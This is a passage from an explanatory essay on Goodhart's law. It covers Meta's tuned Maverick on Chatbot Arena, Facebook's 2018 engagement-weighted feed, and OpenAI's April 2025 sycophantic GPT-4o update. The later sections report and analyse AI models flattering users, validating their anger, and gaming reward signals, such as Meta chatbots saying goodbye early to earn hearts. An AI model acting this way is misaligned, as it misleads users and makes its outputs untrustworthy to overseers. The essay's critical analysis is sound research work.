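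These correlations come from votes people had already cast. LMSYS notes, for example, that writing out its reasoning can make a model's answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove credit for some real quality as well as for padding. A randomized experiment could separate the two, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some.

Style control moved the experimental Maverick only from 2nd place to 5th, still far above the released version's 32nd place on the ordinary leaderboard, so length and formatting probably explain only a modest part of the gap. In *Sentiment Control*, Arena's operators also adjusted for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which they used a Google model to classify. The experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7, which writes more neutrally, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, about what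 a 100-point lead would produce. That comparison does not adjust for which models wrote the answers, and the models that wrote more positive answers may also have been better.

Causal Goodhart is the most natural label for this part of the gap, because Meta intervened on its model to raise the score, and longer, livelier answers can win votes without being more useful. Garrabrant's test also supports this label, since a model that reached 1417 without any tuning for the site would probably be stronger in general than one tuned to reach it.

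How much of the gap deserves the label depends on what the goal includes. People who use a chatbot every day may really want friendly, well-organized answers. Arena took this view when it defended private testing, and called helping models fit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing", The Decoder reports. But voters see only one exchange and bear no consequences if the answer is wrong. They may also reward flattery, which caused OpenAI trouble with GPT-4o later that month. The released version of Maverick did reasonably well on standard tests and badly on long texts, but those results provide little evidence of whether the experimental version was any better at the same work.

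The adversarial label fits too. Meta knew what the leaderboard measured and wanted a high place on it, whereas readers wanted to know how good the model was. In Meta's defense, the announcement included the words "experimental chat version", and Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Still, most readers would have taken 1417 as the score of the model they could download. Publishing one model's score to promote another is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant describe as an intervention on the metric itself, since it raises the advertised number without changing the product.

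The evidence for extremal Goodhart is weaker. Maverick's score of 1417 was within the range already on the leaderboard, since another model had scored higher. Its answers may have been unusually chatty, but there are no data on whether answers stayed useful at moderate levels of chattiness and lost their usefulness at higher ones.

### Training on the voters' questions

Private testing also gives a developer data, because each battle supplies a real user's question and testing more versions collects more of them. In their own trial, Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one version and 19.4% with three. Old questions are useful because people repeat them. Of the prompts they saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

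To see how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the proportion of that data in the training mix. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to check whether the model had improved more generally.

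| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU results hardly changed. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of one test without improving in general.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is not Chatbot Arena. It is a static test with no human votes, so the experiment does not establish a 112% gain (from 23.5% to 49.9%) on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the human ones, but that correlation might not hold once someone trains a model for the test. For instance, GPT-4o, the judge, may reward habits of style in the Arena data more than people would.

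The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem, because practice at answering users' questions could make a model a much better assistant without teaching it more chemistry or law. A fairer test would have used open-ended questions from people who had never visited Arena. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps with Arena-like questions, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to other uses.

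### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version it tests and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, allows developers to test multiple versions anonymously, see the results in private, and withdraw a version before testing is complete. Developers also receive conversation data from the tests. The policy prohibits stopping a test once it has begun only if the model is already public.

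Arena adopted a remedy for scores inflated by luck. If it tested a model before release, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in after release. In 2025 it had planned to do this only when more than ten versions were tested in parallel, and it promised 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers every model tested before release but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

New votes correct the winning version's inflated score because their errors are independent of the ones that helped it win, but they do so more slowly if Arena also keeps the old votes. If the best of 27 equal versions starts 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 9,000 new votes to the old ones reduces the error to about 3 points. Using only the new votes removes it at once. Arena sometimes does use only newer votes. In July 2026, it rescored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using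 only votes from July 1 onward, although Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives no reason.

Other rules address what happened with Maverick. A model must be publicly available to appear on the leaderboard. If a developer wants a score shortly before general release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules should prevent a company from promoting one model with another's score, but a company can still tune its released model to please voters.

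Style control is Arena's main defense against that. By October 2026 it was the default view of the text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. It can only correct for features that someone has thought to measure, as the experimental Maverick's tone and emojis showed. Arena keeps finding new ones. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles midway. It found that voters favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so it added a term for each effect to the fit.

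Arena has also started ranking models on signals from long working sessions, where it relies less on votes. One of these signals, steerability, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. According to the changelog, models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and models that got things right the first time earned no credit. Like the hospital's cost score, this was a poor measure even before anyone optimized for it. Arena replaced the formula in September 2026.

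## Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking by comments and reactions

Facebook users in effect vote on a post when they comment on it or react with an emoji, though few of them mean to, unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena. In January 2018 the company, now called Meta, gave some of these votes more influence over its News Feed, the personalized list of posts that users see first. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to help people have "more meaningful social interactions" instead of aiming for relevant content, as Fortune (2018) reported.

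Within a year, Facebook staff were warning that the change had made the feed angrier. The public learned of this in 2021 from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described many of these documents in their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

Facebook's stated goal G was users' well-being. Zuckerberg cited research finding that interacting with other people was better for well-being than passively consuming media, especially video. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, likewise promised a feed with more connection and less "consuming media in isolation". The proxy M was a points total called MSI, after the slogan. Using MSI as a proxy for well-being depended on the assumption that a post with more comments is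 better for the person reading it. Research on active and passive use does not show this, because it only compares ways of spending time.

Facebook also had a less publicized motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. MSI slowed the fall in comments and, in most tests, increased the number of people using Facebook each day. If engagement was the real goal, MSI was a fairly good proxy with side effects. The verdict below is based on well-being, Facebook's stated goal.

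### How Facebook counted interactions

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the weights that Facebook chose for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). It multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger earned 9 points, the same as nine likes at full weight.

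The feed has to rank a post before a user has responded to it, so it works with predictions. In simplified form, and leaving out closeness:

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(comment) + …

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30, whatever the comment's content, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. A post about a divisive topic, with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, scores 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95. The divisive post ranks above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

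Facebook set these weights in little more than a month. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and found that they cared more about who they interacted with than how. Many put little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts people would write as a result. The weights thus partly reflected what keeps people posting rather than what makes them better off. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society told Metz that the research looked limited, since the document describing it doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

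Before the launch, at least one employee asked on an internal message board whether weighting a reaction five times as much as a like would fill the feed with controversial posts, and colleagues answered that it might.

### Did the display change, or the production?

Re-sorting the feed immediately changes which existing posts people see. If the posts that draw the most comments barely benefit their readers, the score rises but well-being does not. This is causal Goodhart, and Facebook can cause it alone. An adversarial effect takes longer, because publishers first have to notice which posts rank highly and then write more like them. One can distinguish the two effects by checking whether the ranking changed which posts people saw or which posts publishers wrote.

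A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to separate the ranking's effect from the publishers' response afterwards. Suppose 10% of available posts are hostile, and the new ranking doubles their share of the feed to 20%. Publishers notice, and soon 20% of what they write is hostile, so the feed reaches 40%. Of the 30 added percentage points, 10 come from the ranking alone, 10 come from the new posts alone and would appear even in an unranked feed, and 10 require both. A researcher who arrives at this stage and compares the ranked feed with an unranked one will find 40% against 20%, but will not see that the unranked feed has itself risen from 10%.

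Facebook's internal tests on random groups of users also can't measure how ranking changes what publishers write, because publishers write the same posts for both groups. This makes the tests useful, since any difference between the groups comes from how Facebook displays the posts.

Users can also change what they post without trying to exploit the ranking, so such a change is not necessarily adversarial. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from May 2018 in which an employee argued that good ranking hides posts from people one has little in common with. Adding a "friend" then has almost no downside, and people share less personal material.

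### What the ranking did by itself

The best available internal evidence concerns a part of the formula that staff called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in the spring of 2020.

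Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, described plans for a wider test. For a month, 3% of users in most of the countries Facebook considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the US, would get one of three ranking changes, and another 1% would serve as a control group. One change removed the downstream boost for all content, which the staff behind the test wrote already had "proven effects" on misinformation. These tests changed only the ranking, so they bear on the causal effect, but they measured misinformation and inflammatory posts, not well-being, and they did not change the main weight on comments.

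Other documents suggest how the score diverged from users' interests. According to a December 2019 internal report described in CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, users who commented to express dislike did not realize that Facebook would treat the comment as engagement and show them more of what they disliked. Users had also told Facebook what they wanted to see more of, but the company ignored them for "business reasons", according to the report.

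*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* has since proposed the same loop for X, formerly Twitter, in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values and the ranking then shows them more of these posts. The data are consistent with this mechanism, but nobody has yet tested it causally.

Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. These surveys come closest to measuring the goal itself, but they can't separate the effect of what Facebook displayed from the effect of changes in what publishers posted, because publishers had already had some months to adapt. The change also did some good, since users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that the emphasis on comments and reshares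 outweighed this benefit.

### What publishers and parties did

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email. A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people are guilty of" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts were struggling. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had its own interest in complaining, since its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously, and one of them found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

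Political parties gave more direct evidence. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative after the change, and explicitly blamed the ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers they had learned that harsh attacks drew the most engagement, and that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

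These people knew about the ranking and say they changed their behavior because of it, which meets both parts of the definition of adversarial Goodhart. It is also a cobra effect, because Facebook's own incentive gave them the motive. However, the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that runs a negative campaign has a motive to blame Facebook for it.

Data from outside the company don't isolate the effect of the ranking change either. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, which could have caused the rise on their own. Pew Research Center (2018) found that Facebook users were increasingly responding with anger to posts by members of the US Congress, but its data end in 2017, before the new ranking began.

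Comparing Facebook with another platform can remove some of this background. Kevin Reuning and colleagues followed the pages of local US parties on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages had jumped on Facebook by the fall of 2018, but not on Twitter. Reuning said the timing fits the ranking change but that nobody can establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Engagement figures also can't show whether Republicans posted differently or Facebook showed the same kind of post more often.

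### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The best study of how ranking changes what users see looked at Twitter rather than Facebook. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

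At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and retweets. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | – | +0.24 |
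| Reader's view of the other political side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The last row matters most for Goodhart's law. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed increases the proxy, time spent on the site, but participants wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen anyway. They slightly preferred the ranking for tweets overall, so the failure was concentrated in political tweets.

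All the tweets already existed when Twitter ranked them, so this evidence is about which tweets users are shown. Milli and colleagues note that ranking may also change what people write, which would put more divisive tweets in the chronological feed too. Their figures would then understate the full effect, as in the example with hostile posts.

The result may not fully apply to Facebook, because Twitter used different weights and following strangers on Twitter is not much like having friends on Facebook. More importantly, the audit compares ranking by engagement with no ranking. Facebook had ranked by likes, comments and shares for years, so in 2018 it went from one engagement formula to another. A company spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change" for this reason. The audit makes it likely that Facebook's feed favored angry posts at the expense of what users wanted, both before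 and after January 2018, but it does not show how much the new weights added to this effect.

### Meta's defense

Facebook employees wrote in internal memos that the ranking encouraged hostile and misleading posts. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," spokesman Andy Stone wrote to the Journal, adding that some partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He is surely right, but the employees' claim was narrower and could be true even if nobody's politics changed.

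On the broader question, the evidence mostly favors Meta. During the 2020 US election, outside academics worked with the company to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. They found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other political side over periods of up to three months. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* found that the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological one did. Both results again concern what the feed shows people. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds doesn't change publishers' incentives, so it cannot rule out harm through what publishers write.

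Lars Backstrom, then a vice president of engineering at Facebook, conceded much more than Stone. He told the Journal that the ranking, "like any optimization," would get "exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that a team was working to limit this.

### The angry reaction and other repairs

Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that angry reactions were especially common on misinformation and on toxic or low-quality political posts. The company cut the angry reaction's weight from 5 points to 1.5 in early 2020 and to zero that September. The Washington Post, citing internal documents, reported in October 2021 that company data scientists found users then got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

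If so, Facebook had been rewarding engagement it didn't need. But the company changed the weights of other reactions in the same overhaul and stopped counting deleted and single-character comments, so removing the angry reaction's points may not account for all of the improvement. Removing those points also did nothing about angry comments, even though one angry comment between friends was worth six angry reactions under the 2018 weights. The choice of zero wasn't purely scientific, since staff had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

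In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing the downstream boost well beyond political and health posts. Zuckerberg was open to testing this but, she wrote, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI to improve well-being, but two years later a proposal to protect users could be rejected because it lowered MSI. In August 2021 the company expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

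*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) counts the 2018 ranking changes among numerous changes over nearly a decade. Platforms often introduce such changes gradually and around elections or other major events, so comparing Facebook before and after any one of them is a risky way to measure its effect.

Meta now also randomly surveys people watching short videos about how well a video matches their interests, as described in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). It uses the answers to train a model that predicts how viewers would answer for other videos. Meta's earlier rules for guessing interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers said more than half of the videos labeled as matches did not match their interests.

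Such a proxy is closer to the goal, but it has its own bias. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in their study by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

### Which variants apply

Facebook intervened on its proxy, the amount people interact, by changing what they saw in order to raise it. This is easy to miss because each ranking decision only chooses among existing posts, which sounds like the safe kind of optimization. Garrabrant's test supports the same conclusion. People who already exchange many comments with friends may well be better off than average, as the research on active use suggests, but that advantage doesn't extend to people whom Facebook has provoked into commenting as much.

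It is less clear whether well-being fell or merely failed to rise along with MSI. The 2018 surveys point to a fall in the quality of the feed, which is not quite the same as a fall in well-being. Facebook tested the scale at several strengths on some users before launch. That experiment could have settled the question if it had also tracked those users' well-being.

Extremal Goodhart may have contributed if a moderate emphasis on comments was harmless and a strong one was not, but there are no data on this. MSI was also a bad measure for some of the people it covered, which caused trouble that had nothing to do with optimization. In Myanmar, for example, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet it earned the same 5 points as a "love".

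The causal label therefore deserves high confidence for ranking by engagement in general and moderate confidence for the 2018 change, where the main evidence is the tests of the downstream boost. Some publishers and political parties also very likely adapted to the ranking on purpose, because they told Facebook so. How much of the anger on Facebook came from them is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to compare what the same publishers wrote before and after the change with what they wrote for platforms that had not changed their ranking.

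## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. The new version praised users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it for this reason three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

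ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update gave these ratings a new role in training. The goal G is to help users, for example to explore ideas and make decisions, and the proxy M is their approval. Facebook also used people's clicks as a proxy for their benefit, but it only re-sorted posts that people had already written, whereas OpenAI changed what the model writes.

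### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Its account doesn't include the weights of the reward signals or results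 for a version trained without the new one, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

An added signal can change which answer training favors. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a flawed business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal based on user ratings gives them 5 and 9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Training therefore favors the flattering answer once w exceeds one third. Two changes that would each leave w below one third on their own could together raise it above that.

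### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as math, coding and chat, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares results from a small share of users given the new version with results from those on the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It gave the favorable test results more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the update.

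The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which an agreeable model can raise. It was therefore likely to be biased toward flattery, as the new training signal was.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

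### Three explanations

That explanation is compatible with at least three different failures.

- *Extremal.* Approval was a good guide to helpfulness in the usual range, but training pushed the model towards answers unlike any that users had rated before.
- *Causal.* Helpful answers tend to win approval, but so does agreeing with the user, which need not help at all. Training raised approval partly by the second route.
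- *Wrong target.* Many users simply like flattery. Their ratings reflected this accurately from the start, and the mistake was to treat the ratings as a measure of helpfulness, much as the hospital treated cost as a measure of need.

OpenAI could test these by training several copies of the model that differ only in the weight on user ratings, then measuring how much each copy helps people. This would show how helpfulness changes as the weight increases. It would also help to know whether higher-rated answers were more helpful before anyone trained on the ratings.

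| Explanation | Helpfulness as the weight rises from zero | Were better-rated answers more helpful beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal | Rises or holds steady, then falls | Yes |
| Causal | Stays flat or falls from the start | Yes |
| Wrong target | Stays flat or falls from the start | Hardly or not at all |

The curve distinguishes the extremal explanation from the other two, and the last column distinguishes those two from each other. A curve that falls from the start would be strong evidence against the extremal explanation. A curve with a peak would be weaker evidence for it, because the curve could peak even if the relationship between ratings and helpfulness never changed. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, so a little weight on the ratings might improve the model by correcting errors, while more weight might make it worse by encouraging flattery.

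### Meta's three points on the curve

Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a curve. The closest public data come from a Meta paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and do so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving the reward model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

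| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose almost in proportion to the weight. Helpfulness fell with the first increase in weight and then slightly faster, by about 6 points for each further 0.1. Han and colleagues also report that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated. This pattern fits the causal row of the table of explanations, because hearts went with helpfulness in ordinary data but training on them lowered it.

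People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, but saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation better. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

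Three points give only a crude curve, which would miss a peak below 0.1. The 9.7% increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score is itself a proxy, because it comes from another reward model, trained on the preferences of paid annotators. Part of the loss may also be unrelated to hearts. Han and colleagues point out that a model can be optimized only so much, so adding any objective leaves less optimization for helpfulness.

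A later Meta project offers better support for the extremal explanation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built to increase engagement. Meta checked each version by how often a reward model scored its answers above the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on prompts from users. Version 12 won 70.7%, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. On conversations from inside the company, its win rate was only 43.7%. Meta concluded that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and it now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

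This is the pattern we would expect from extremal Goodhart. But it comes from only one failed version, which also differed from neighboring versions in other ways, such as a sudden increase in emojis. The proxy was also a general preference model, not a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When Meta's team built models that predict a thumbs-up, it decided against training on them directly because users rarely reward a clarifying question and tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Meta used these predictions only to help rank candidate answers.

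### Where the preference for agreement comes from

Training can amplify sycophancy only if the reward already favors agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the condition for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. When a prompt contains a user's false belief, weak optimization increases sycophancy if answers that endorse the belief receive a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under strong optimization, the highest rewards matter more than the averages, so a few flattering answers with extreme scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections have the higher average reward.

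Selecting the best of N answers is the simplest example of the effect. It can make a model much more or much less sycophantic, depending on how the reward model ranks the answers. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers endorse the user's mistake and the rest correct it. If the reward model ranks every endorsement above every correction, the selected answer is a correction only when all N answers are. The chance of selecting an endorsement is then 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 59% for 4 answers and 97% for 16. If the reward model ranks the endorsements last instead, the chance with 4 answers is 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2%.

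Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor sycophancy. They wrote prompts containing mistaken beliefs, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, using the reward model to choose among more answers increased sycophancy, and on the rest it reduced it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), selecting more strongly with a reward model called Starling made a chatbot's feedback on poems less sycophantic. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on the reward model and the question.

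Thumbs ratings may be a particularly bad source of training feedback because the ChatGPT user who rates an answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy in this situation, since the user is likely to share any mistake in the prompt.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group sycophancy with padding and flashy formatting as traits that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task. That is close to the definition of causal Goodhart. But in the idealized case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training only changes how often the model gives each of the answers it could already write. Intervening on the model then amounts to selecting among its answers, which blurs the distinction that Garrabrant's test relies on.

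### How flattery affects users

People's ratings would be a safer target if people noticed flattery and marked it down. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third with 801.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales (eight-point for trust). Those who had talked to the approving model

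- rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, an increase of 25%;
- were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship;
- rated the answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model 8% to 9% more;
- were 13% more likely to want to use it again for similar questions.

The other two experiments gave people written scenarios in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects on judgment were larger. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not make them less susceptible to it. In their comments, participants called the approving model objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, and raters cannot mark a model down for a bias they have not noticed.

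Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has no neutral condition. One model told people they were right and the other told them they were wrong, so the ratings might reflect a dislike of criticism more than a taste for flattery. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, fill part of this gap by testing four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and in another, 198 people got feedback on their own emails. When the researchers separately challenged the models' answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the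 most sycophantic one 8.7%.

Users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Approval seems to rise as a model becomes more agreeable and then level off, while accuracy keeps falling. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. The studies also found less harm than Cheng and colleagues did, with no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails.

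Even careful users may be unable to rate sycophantic answers correctly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who reasons perfectly but receives only examples that fit their hypothesis. Suppose the user thinks a hidden rule produces rising even numbers, when it actually produces any rising numbers. An assistant that offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14 gives true examples, but each one makes the user more confident in the wrong rule. The sequence 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, but the user never sees it and so has good reason to give the assistant a thumbs-up.

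### Which explanation fits best

The causal explanation has the most support. Agreeing with users raises ratings in controlled experiments and often raises reward model scores. In Meta's tests, helpfulness fell as soon as training gave weight to users' heart reactions. But moderate confidence seems right, because none of this evidence comes from the April update itself and OpenAI attributes the failure to several changes in combination.

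The wrong-target explanation is also partly true. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it lacked the older model's personality. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Warmth may be a large part of what helps people who want companionship. But the GPT-4o these users missed was milder than the April version, which many had found too flattering to use. In online posts collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users valued ChatGPT's support as a kind of therapy, while others wrote that they could no longer trust its judgment.

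Extremal Goodhart could explain why a tendency people had tolerated for months became intolerable within days. Meta's version 12 shows that such a break can happen, but there is no measurement of GPT-4o's helpfulness at lower weights that would reveal one. Adversarial Goodhart has the least support, since nothing suggests that users used the thumbs buttons to manipulate the model.

### After the rollback

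OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavior or personality problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates. These measures would make a bad model easier to catch but do less to fix the reward used in training. Neither account says that OpenAI stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

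OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback in the reward "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help if people tire of flattery, as many did in April. It might not help with subtler flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to return to the model that had given them approving responses.

Later models still have the problem. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. In Naveed and Fain's tests, published in November 2026, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated views on 71.7% of questions about language research. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 54.8%. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so OpenAI's largest models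 may do better.

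## AI agents that manipulate their own scoring

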